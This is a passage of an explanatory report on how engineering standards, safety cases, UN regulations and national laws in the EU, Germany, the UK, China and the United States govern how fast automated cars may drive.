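Engineers first gather evidence from known situations. They check separately that the sensors detect a half-hidden child, that the planner slows the car before a child appears, and that the brakes respond as expected. They can also test the whole car in a simulator and on a track, with a dummy that steps out at different distances. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes how to combine such results. For each type of situation, engineers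 multiply how often it occurs by the chance of a crash and by the severity of the crash, then add up the products.

That sum leaves out situations nobody thought of, so ISO 21448 also requires evidence about them, usually from long drives in real traffic. Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten ways of reducing this driving, including simulation, and concluded that none could replace it completely. After release, the company has to keep monitoring its cars to check whether its estimate of the remaining risk was right.

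A car can pass every step and still drive faster than it should. The criterion in the example tolerates a fast pass every 25 kilometres because human drivers are careless too. Slowing from 40 to 30 km/h for 200 metres adds six seconds to the trip, which the federal rate values at about four cents for one passenger. Under ALARP, the company would have to make the car slow down every time, however badly people drive. ISO 21448 allows either justification, so two companies could both follow it and choose different speeds for the same street. ISO has marked the standard for revision.

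### Writing the safety case

UL 4600 centres on the safety case, a structured argument, backed by all this evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the school street, the case might claim that the car always drives slowly enough to stop for a child who steps out from between parked cars. The company would support that claim with the speed rule, the test results and the reasons for the assumed distances. A reviewer could then ask why the company assumed 8 metres and not 5.

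UL 4600 goes further than the ISO standards in some respects. Koopman and Widen explain that its definition of a loss includes damage to property and the environment and injuries to animals. UL 4600 also strongly recommends adding up the risks across the whole vehicle, which would reveal a car with hundreds of hazards that each look small on their own.

But the company that writes the safety case also decides what "safe" means in it. A lenient company could define the acceptable risk so that 40 km/h passes, and only a critical reviewer would stop it. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) describes "safe enough" as an argument and not just a number. Such an argument is only as reliable as the scrutiny it gets, but outsiders rarely see a complete safety case.

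ISO/TS 5083 brings these methods together for automated driving systems that don't need constant supervision within their approved conditions. ISO (2025) published it in April to replace a 2020 technical report. It covers design, testing and operation, and developers who follow it must define their own criteria for acceptable risk. Calculations that compare a car's risk with a benchmark appear only as examples. The specification also covers changes to cars already in service. This matters for speed because an update can add a faster setting overnight, and an update led Waymo's cars to drive past stopped school buses.

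The specification doesn't apply to systems that were already in operation or under development when it came out, including the robotaxis then on the road. ISO has marked it for revision.

Companies still build their safety cases in different ways. Waymo (2025) uses twelve criteria to decide whether the remaining risk is low enough for a deployment, and acknowledges that the industry has no agreed method. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, by Waymo researchers Favaro, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), presents the approach as guidelines for approval.

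### Assumptions and ethics

Any claim that a car can stop in time depends on assumptions about what other people might do. IEEE 2846 requires a model such as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety to state certain assumptions, including how fast another road user might be moving, how hard a car ahead might brake and how long a driver takes to respond. On the school street, the company would have to state how fast it assumes a hidden child might run. It could still choose a low figure that lets the car drive faster, but a regulator or a rival could see that figure and challenge it.

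ISO 39003 gives ethical guidance to designers of vehicles that can drive themselves everywhere, which don't exist yet. It covers how designers should consider the way their software makes decisions that affect people's safety, but it doesn't specify what those decisions should be. A company could follow it and still give a passenger's time too much weight against a child's safety.

### Two tests of "safe enough"

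The ISO standards define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. A risk is unreasonable if society would judge it unacceptable in its context, according to "valid societal moral concepts". This definition allows for some risk, which a useful car can't avoid. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) notes that developers have to balance safety against mobility and that people accept some risk when they see enough benefit. But the definition doesn't specify who decides what society would find unacceptable, or how much benefit would justify a risk.

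The other common test is whether the car causes less harm than human drivers would, which replaces a moral judgement with a comparison of numbers. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving adopted this test, called "positive risk balance", in 2017 as a condition for approving such cars.

A car can pass either test and fail the other. In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, the engineer Koopman imagines a city where every car drives as well as an average 18-year-old. The cars have no identifiable defect to prompt a recall, so in practice they would count as free of unreasonable risk. But the streets would be more dangerous than they are now, because most of today's drivers are older and safer.

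The human comparison has the opposite weakness, because it hardly limits the speed of a fleet that is already much safer than human drivers. If Waymo's cars drove 10 per cent faster and the power model held, their advantage over human drivers in injury crashes would shrink only from 82 to 78 per cent. The company could still pass the test easily while injuring more people to save its passengers a few minutes.

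Koopman and Widen describe a related problem, which they call a risk subsidy. Suppose a company adds automatic emergency braking to a car and then adds software that drives worse than a person. The car may still be safer than the average vehicle on the road, because many older vehicles lack emergency braking. Koopman and Widen cite a 2023 analysis by Noah Goodall in which early users of one automation feature had an estimated 11 per cent more crashes with it on than with it off.

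The result also depends on which human drivers the cars are compared with. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times the rate on the safest. A fleet that kept to the safest roads could look about five times as safe as the average human driver on the most dangerous ones without driving any better. Even if the comparison is fair, people may want self-driving cars to be more than slightly safer than human drivers. Koopman and Widen cite a 2018 study by Liu and colleagues, which found that people might tolerate cars four to five times as safe as human drivers but would broadly accept them only if they were a hundred times as safe.

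### When the average hides a group

Like Hölzer, Koopman objects that a better average can hide new danger to some people. He imagines that self-driving cars replace all human drivers in the United States, and yearly road deaths fall from about 40,000 to 10,000. But everyone killed is a child in a marked school crossing, hit by a speeding car that ran a red light. Almost nobody would accept these cars, even though they are much safer than human drivers on average.

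Koopman admits the example is extreme, but uses it to introduce "risk hot spots", patterns of harm or near misses with something in common, such as a type of victim, a broken traffic law or a design flaw. A car that doesn't slow down near schools creates a risk hot spot. So do the cars that illegally passed school buses, although those incidents have caused no known injuries.

A well-known reply is Nidhi Kalra and David Groves's 2017 argument that people should not reject good self-driving cars because they aren't perfect. In Koopman's own example, the cars save 30,000 people a year, so holding back the whole fleet for a month to protect the children would lead to 2,500 more deaths. Releasing the cars and fixing the flaw afterwards would save more people, though children would be harmed until it was fixed.

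This is a serious argument against banning a whole fleet over one flaw, but a company rarely has to choose between banning the fleet and accepting the flaw. It can keep its cars away from schools for an hour in the morning, or limit them to 30 km/h there, and still get most of the benefit everywhere else. In Koopman's example, the cars would only have to obey speed limits and red lights. Kalra and Groves's argument is strongest when a flaw is hard to fix or avoid.

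Pedestrians and cyclists as a whole have shared in Waymo's safety gains, but smaller groups could still be worse off. The published figures don't separate out children near schools, for example, or people in wheelchairs.

Koopman proposes replacing the single average with several minimum requirements. A fleet would have to be at least as safe as human drivers overall, and it could not substantially raise the risk for any identifiable group. It would also have to drive defensively, obey traffic law unless it had a good reason not to, and have no known defect serious enough for a recall. A good result on one requirement could not make up for failing another. The requirements work like the thresholds in a planner, which stop a passenger's saved time from outweighing a cyclist's safety.

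The requirement to drive defensively affects speed most directly. Waymo's model driver tests only how the car responds to a visible conflict, so Koopman would also check whether the car had slowed below the limit around unpredictable pedestrians before any of them got in its way. The car on the school street would fail that check even if no child stepped into the road.

He also wants to count deaths per person instead of per mile, since cheap robotaxis could lead people to travel more or give up safer public transport. One reader of his essay replied that the extra trips also have value. The reader noted that a strictly enforced 40 mph (64 km/h) limit on American motorways would prevent crashes, but that society would not and should not accept it.

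It is also hard to protect every group using crash data alone. Suppose that a fleet halves the risk for each of 20 small groups, and that human drivers would have injured three people in each group over the same distance. There is still a 74 per cent probability that, by chance, at least one group has more than three injuries. A regulator who acted on every such result would often punish a fleet that had made everyone safer, but waiting for certainty could leave a group in danger for years. For small groups, it makes more sense to look for a cause in the design, as in the school-street analysis, because engineers can find a missing speed rule before the car hits anyone.

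## What do laws and regulators require?

Engineering standards let each company decide how much risk is acceptable, so the law has to settle who checks that decision. On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum on vehicle rules approved the first worldwide requirements for automated driving systems. They are set out in Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185, which have largely the same technical content. Neither sets a maximum speed, and as of early December 2026, neither yet binds any manufacturer.

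### How the UN rules become binding

There are two instruments because there are two treaties. The 1958 Agreement covers places where an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it, such as the EU, the UK, Japan and South Korea. Its UN Regulations bind the countries that apply them, and an approval granted in one counts in the others. The 1998 Agreement also includes the United States, China and Canada. It produces templates that each country may turn into national rules, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains.

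Twelve parties, including the United States, China and the EU, voted for GTR No. 26 and three abstained, according to the meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). A yes vote commits a country to little. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each party is expected to start a national process and, if it finds it can't adopt the text, to tell the forum why. In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own regulations.

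UN Regulation No. 185 is still formally a draft. The UN notified governments of it on 30 July 2026, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months (United Nations (2026)). It therefore can't take effect before the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported a wait of about one month, which can't be right for this regulation. In the EU, publication in the Official Journal then completes the process, according to the European Commission (2025).

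According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a guidance document will explain how to apply both texts, but the forum may not adopt it until March 2027. Manufacturers could so apply for approval before official guidance exists. The forum also plans at least two rounds of amendments, with final proposals due by January 2029.

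### What the UN rules ask of the car

The draft GTR of January 2026 requires a car to perform "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver" and to be free from unreasonable risk. The manufacturer argues in a safety case that its car meets these requirements, and an authority or assessor reviews the argument. Sidley notes that the draft has no numerical performance requirements.

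Two other clauses bear directly on speed. The first is that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause collisions". The US car industry's trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), objects that no driving system could comply with an absolute ban, because sensors have blind spots, people behave unpredictably and cars need room to stop. It would prefer a rule that bans only unreasonable risk.

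The objection is only partly right, since the clause forbids causing collisions, not being involved in them. How strict the clause is depends on the meaning of "cause". Suppose a car passes parked vehicles at the legal limit of 40 km/h and hits a child who steps out. If the car's speed counts as a cause, the clause requires it to slow down wherever someone may be hidden. If only the child's step into the road counts, the clause requires little more than Responsibility-Sensitive Safety does. The draft acknowledges in a footnote that causation is complicated.

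The second clause requires a car to "comply with traffic rules in accordance with the application of relevant law" where it is driving, with no exception for passengers who are in a hurry. A company might be able to argue that the word "application" allows a car to go a few km/h over the limit where police tolerate it, but that would be a generous reading of a clause about compliance.

The Alliance says that such a duty can't work as a US federal standard, because states and cities write the traffic laws and nobody could certify separate software for each of them. The AAMVA (2026), which represents the officials who run motor-vehicle departments in North America, wants the duty made more explicit. It asks that cars recognise local speed limits and that local authorities have a way to tell operators about school zones and roadworks. The industry has a fair point about the legal form of US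 standards, but no engineering excuse, because a car has to know the speed limit on every street it uses anyway.

A car must also avoid unreasonable disruption to traffic. This duty is a weak justification for keeping up with drivers who are speeding, because the same rules require the car to obey the speed limit, and it's hard to see how doing so could be unreasonable. The guidance on disruption was still changing in May 2026.

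The rules mostly leave the choice of speed to the safety case. Manufacturers must describe the conditions their car is built for, including the speed limits of its roads. A June 2025 proposal, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2025), would have merged the draft's separate duties on speed and distance into a general duty to adapt to conditions. A general duty is sensible because the right speed beside a school changes with the time of day, but it gives assessors no figure to check.

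The rules treat the user mainly as someone who switches the system on, takes back control or misuses it. Under a separate proposal, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, an adjustable speed limiter would switch off whenever the automated system takes over. A driver who had capped her car at 40 km/h would then lose the cap. This makes some sense because the software becomes responsible for the speed, but a request to go slower rarely endangers anyone, and the car could safely keep the cap.

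After release, manufacturers must report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where required, and submit safety data every year, according to *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026). The listed events include collisions, emergency manoeuvres and driving outside the approved conditions, but not speeding that hurts nobody. AAMVA asked for an international database of traffic violations, which would cover such speeding.

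The rules also assume that a car's software doesn't change its driving behaviour while on the road. A car therefore can't learn to speed from the traffic around it during a trip. Its manufacturer can still train new software on that traffic and release it as an update.

### National rules compared

The UN texts leave fines and compensation to national law. The table gives the position in December 2026 for cars that drive without supervision.

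| | Status | May the car exceed the limit? | Who answers for speeding? | May it weigh personal traits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Regulation 2022/1426 in force | No | Left to member states | No |
| Germany | 2021 act in force | No | The keeper pays for injuries; fines fit badly | No |
| UK | 2024 act passed, safety principles in draft | No, under the draft | The authorised company or licensed operator | No express ban |
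| China | National standard applies from July 2027 | No | Varies; in Shenzhen, the owner or manager | No known national ban |
| United States | No federal standard for automated driving | Only where state law lets any driver do so | Varies by state | No federal ban |

Driver assistance is a separate matter, covered by UN Regulation No. 171, which leaves responsibility with the driver (text on EUR-Lex).

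### The EU and Germany: limits on weighing lives

The EU approves automated driving systems under Regulation 2022/1426. Its performance rules, as adopted in 2022, require a car to drive at safe speeds and respect speed limits. Its recitals also call for documents showing that the system poses no unreasonable safety risks to the car's occupants or other road users.

Unlike the UN drafts, the regulation suggests a numerical target. According to a footnote, a manufacturer could aim for no more than one death per 10 million hours of operation. At an average of 50 km/h, that is 2 deaths per billion kilometres, less than a third of the current US rate. Measuring deaths per hour instead of per kilometre makes extra speed look worse, because a faster car covers more kilometres in each hour. Under the power model, driving 10 per cent faster raises fatal crashes by 46 per cent per kilometre but by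 61 per cent per hour. But time spent waiting at traffic lights lowers the hourly rate, which makes a car look safer than it is.

The number is only indicative, and manufacturers may justify a different one. In comments on the draft, ETSC, the European road-safety group, argued that regulators should set the acceptable level and manufacturers should show that they meet it. It also complained that nobody would verify that cars meet the requirement to anticipate danger. The second complaint matters more for speed, because nobody would check behaviour such as slowing down before a child appears.

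Germany's Act on Autonomous Driving of 2021 allows driverless cars in approved areas. Each car has a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch it off remotely or approve a manoeuvre. If the car could continue only by breaking traffic law, it must put itself in a safe state. For example, if a delivery van blocked its lane on a street with a solid centre line, the car would stop and suggest a way round the van for the supervisor to approve. The act does not allow the car to speed on its own initiative, even if a passenger is ill.

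The car's keeper, usually the operating company, is liable for injuries without proof of fault. German speeding fines target the person driving, so it is harder to determine whom to fine when a driverless car speeds. The authorities can still act against the company's permit, but a single offence may matter less to a company with hundreds of cars than to a driver who risks her licence.

The act also reflects the work of Germany's 2017 ethics commission, which wanted a strict ban on choosing between potential victims by age, sex, or physical or mental condition. The commission thought programming a car to reduce the number of injuries could be justifiable, but said that people who create the risks of travel must not sacrifice those who had no part in creating them.

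The act gives the highest priority to protecting human life and forbids a car facing an unavoidable choice between lives from weighing them by personal characteristics. The EU regulation contains nearly the same ban and also forbids the car from putting the lives of people outside it below those of its occupants. A company therefore couldn't sell a fully automated car in the EU that always saved its owner first, an approach a Mercedes representative once proposed.

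These bans still allow a car to be more careful around children. A car that slows down beside a school is taking account of how children behave, and it puts nobody else in danger. The bans apply to choices between lives, such as steering towards an old man to spare a child, so they have little effect on ordinary speed. A car that passes cyclists too fast all day puts each of them at a small risk to save its passengers a few minutes. Neither ban covers that trade, and the car may never face an unavoidable choice between lives.

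### The UK: a company in place of the driver

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 moves responsibility for driving from people to companies. A company has to get its car authorised and answer for how the car drives. A person in the driving seat can't be prosecuted for the way the car drives itself. If nobody has to be ready to take over, a licensed operator oversees the trip. Regulators can fine the authorised company or the operator, or restrict its cars. An injured person claims from the vehicle's insurer, which can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

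To be authorised, a car must be able to drive safely and legally. The act defines "legally" as having an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence, so one misread sign would not automatically disqualify a car. A deliberate policy of driving 10 per cent over the speed limit would be very hard to reconcile with that definition.

The government has yet to finish the details. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation published in June, proposes ten safety principles that ministers would have to consider when authorising a car. They cover obeying speed limits, predicting hazards and acting on them early, and leaving safe margins for the road and the weather. Together these would count against a car that drove past a school at the limit as children were leaving.

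The principles deal with how risk is distributed in everyday driving better than the German and EU bans do, though they don't mention trade-offs between lives. A car should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users" and take particular care around those most at risk, such as pedestrians, cyclists, children and disabled people. A fleet that protected its passengers by endangering cyclists would fail this test, even if total injuries fell. How large an increase counts as "disproportionate" remains open.

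### China: a detailed standard on the way

China published its mandatory standard for automated driving, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026. It will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028, according to GlobalAutoRegs. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records China's representative telling the UN working party that the national rules build on the draft global technical regulation (GTR) but are more detailed.

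The standard covers Level 3 systems, which drive themselves in certain conditions but need a person to take over on request. If the person doesn't respond, the car must drive safely to the roadside or, if a severe fault makes that too dangerous, stop in its lane. This is more careful than a rule that only requires the car to stop, because stopping on a motorway can be deadly.

Chinese regulators have also capped speed through individual approvals. When the industry ministry approved the first two Level 3 cars in December 2025, it limited one to 50 km/h in congested traffic and the other to 80 km/h. Such a cap is crude, but it prevents a passenger or the car's planning software from choosing a higher speed.

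China's national traffic law forbids any motor vehicle to exceed the posted speed limit. Under Shenzhen's 2022 rules, police deal with the driver after a traffic offence. If the car has no driver, they deal with its owner or manager instead, and nobody gets points on a licence. National law has no equally clear rule for cars without a driver.

### The United States: recalls after the fact

US law doesn't require anyone to approve how a car drives before it goes on sale. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, which must be objective and measurable. NHTSA has said that it wrote those standards on the assumption that a human would be driving. A company can therefore use a software update to change how fast its robotaxis drive without first getting federal approval.

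NHTSA can act afterwards if it finds a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety. It in effect used this power when Tesla recalled software that let its cars roll through stop signs. It can also apply pressure without a recall. In a July 2026 letter to developers of driverless cars, NHTSA (2026) described cars that had driven into emergency scenes and blocked ambulances. It summoned the companies to explain their solutions and threatened enforcement against any that failed to deal with significant safety problems.

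This system works best when a car breaks an obvious rule. When Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses, NHTSA did not need crash statistics, because the cars were visibly breaking the law. The company's first fix came about three months after the software release that caused the problem. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 26 million miles in that time.

A speed policy that stays within the limit gives regulators no such signal. By the earlier calculation, Waymo would need to drive nearly 600 million miles at each speed to have a good chance of detecting the extra injury crashes from driving 10 per cent faster, far more than those 26 million miles. In its inquiry into the Santa Monica collision, NHTSA is trying to judge such a policy from a single crash by asking whether a car travelling below the limit was cautious enough.

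Better data would help a little. Companies have to report certain crashes to NHTSA, which in 2026 sought to renew the requirement (*Agency Information Collection Activities*, 2026). Consumer Reports (2026), the product-testing organisation, wants them to report miles driven as well, since a count of crashes means little without mileage. But even complete mileage data wouldn't be enough to detect a change this small, so someone has to examine the speed policy itself.

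Approval in advance lets an authority do that but doesn't guarantee that it will. An assessor could read a thousand pages on sensors and braking and still not ask how fast the car passes parked vans. Consumer Reports also worries that safety cases in the United States could become paperwork that only the manufacturer judges. It wants an independent review, while the Alliance wants to keep self-certification and doubts that outside testers have the skill to assess these systems. That doubt may be justified today, but it is also a reason to train better testers.

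States set the traffic rules and decide who is responsible for violations. Texas traffic law treats the owner of the automated driving system as the operator. Since July 2026, police in California have been able to send the manufacturer a notice when its driverless car commits an offence. The notice itself carries no fine, but the state can restrict a company's permit. In Minnesota, drivers may exceed the limit by 10 mph (16 km/h) while overtaking on some two-lane roads, so an automated car there might lawfully do the same, but none of these rules lets a passenger pay to go faster.

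Federal rules may follow. NHTSA's list of possible topics for future work, which GlobalAutoRegs dates to October 2026, includes safety cases and compliance with the laws of different jurisdictions. The U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles, and Sidley says it aims to replace today's differing state rules. Consumer Reports wants states and cities to keep their powers, partly because they deal with school zones directly. In its December 2024 survey, 52 per cent of US adults wanted local government to decide whether and how self-driving cars may use local roads, and 21 per cent did not.

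### Is a careful human the right benchmark?

The UN rules and the UK's draft principles both compare a self-driving car with a competent and careful human driver. Such a driver is better than average, but many people who consider themselves careful drivers speed, and a company that used their driving as its standard would build a car that speeds. British government surveys have found that more than two in five cars exceed the limit on 30 mph (48 km/h) roads when traffic is flowing freely.

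The Department for Transport's proposal would close this loophole. Under the proposal, any human data a company uses should represent British drivers who are unimpaired and undistracted and who "follow traffic rules". The nuPlan data would not qualify because its drivers often sped, which made a law-abiding planner look slow.

The computer's faster reactions create a subtler problem. Suppose a careful human driver slows to 30 km/h beside parked cars on a street with a 50 km/h limit. With the reaction times and braking used earlier, she can stop in 13.3 metres, and the computer can stop in the same distance from 44 km/h. If a company measured safety by stopping distance, it could legally let its car drive nearly 50% faster than her and still claim that the car was as safe.

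The computer is less safe than a careful human because the company has used the computer's fast reactions to let it drive faster. If a pedestrian steps out 5 metres ahead, the human hits him at 30 km/h and the computer at 39. On Monfort and Mueller's figures, the higher speed nearly doubles his risk of a serious or fatal injury.

Consumer Reports and the Alliance, which disagree on much else, both complain that nobody can measure the benchmark as written. Regulators can quantify parts of it. UN Regulation No. 157, an earlier rule for automated lane keeping, includes a model driver who takes 0.4 seconds to recognise that another car is cutting in and a further 0.75 seconds to start braking. But those figures describe reactions on a motorway, so a company can't use them to work out how slowly a careful person would drive past a school.

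The Department for Transport considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, but rejected it. The main reason was that crash figures become available only after the cars are on the road, too late for the decision to authorise them. The UK also has no large fleet of self-driving cars, so a company could not collect enough data to prove that it met the target. In addition, collision rates vary between types of road, and some police records are unreliable.

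These reasons are good, since no company could drive the hundreds of millions of miles in Britain that such proof requires before getting permission to operate there. The department's case against a higher standard is weaker. The department says that nobody has defined one, that it would go beyond the UN rules, and that the extra work would delay cars that could save lives. The first objection also applies to "competent and careful". The third matters only if a stricter standard would take long to meet, and programming a car to pass parked cars more slowly would take almost no time.

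The public was also divided in an earlier UK consultation, where 56 per cent of respondents supported the competent and careful standard and 39 per cent opposed it, some because they wanted a more ambitious one. In government workshops, people accepted the standard more readily once they understood that it was higher than the level of the average driver. They described careful driving in terms of behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and choosing a suitable speed, and rarely mentioned statistics.

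British driving examiners and vehicle regulators have adapted the driving test into a list of behaviours for automated cars. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering comparing the cars with people qualified to train as driving examiners. An examiner can fail a car for approaching a row of parked vehicles too fast, even if no pedestrian appears.

The UN guidance may not require such a test. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the proposed text lets manufacturers use a model driver, a list of behaviours or a combination, without any presumption that one is better. A company whose car brakes quickly but approaches too fast would have an obvious reason to choose a model driver that tests only reactions.
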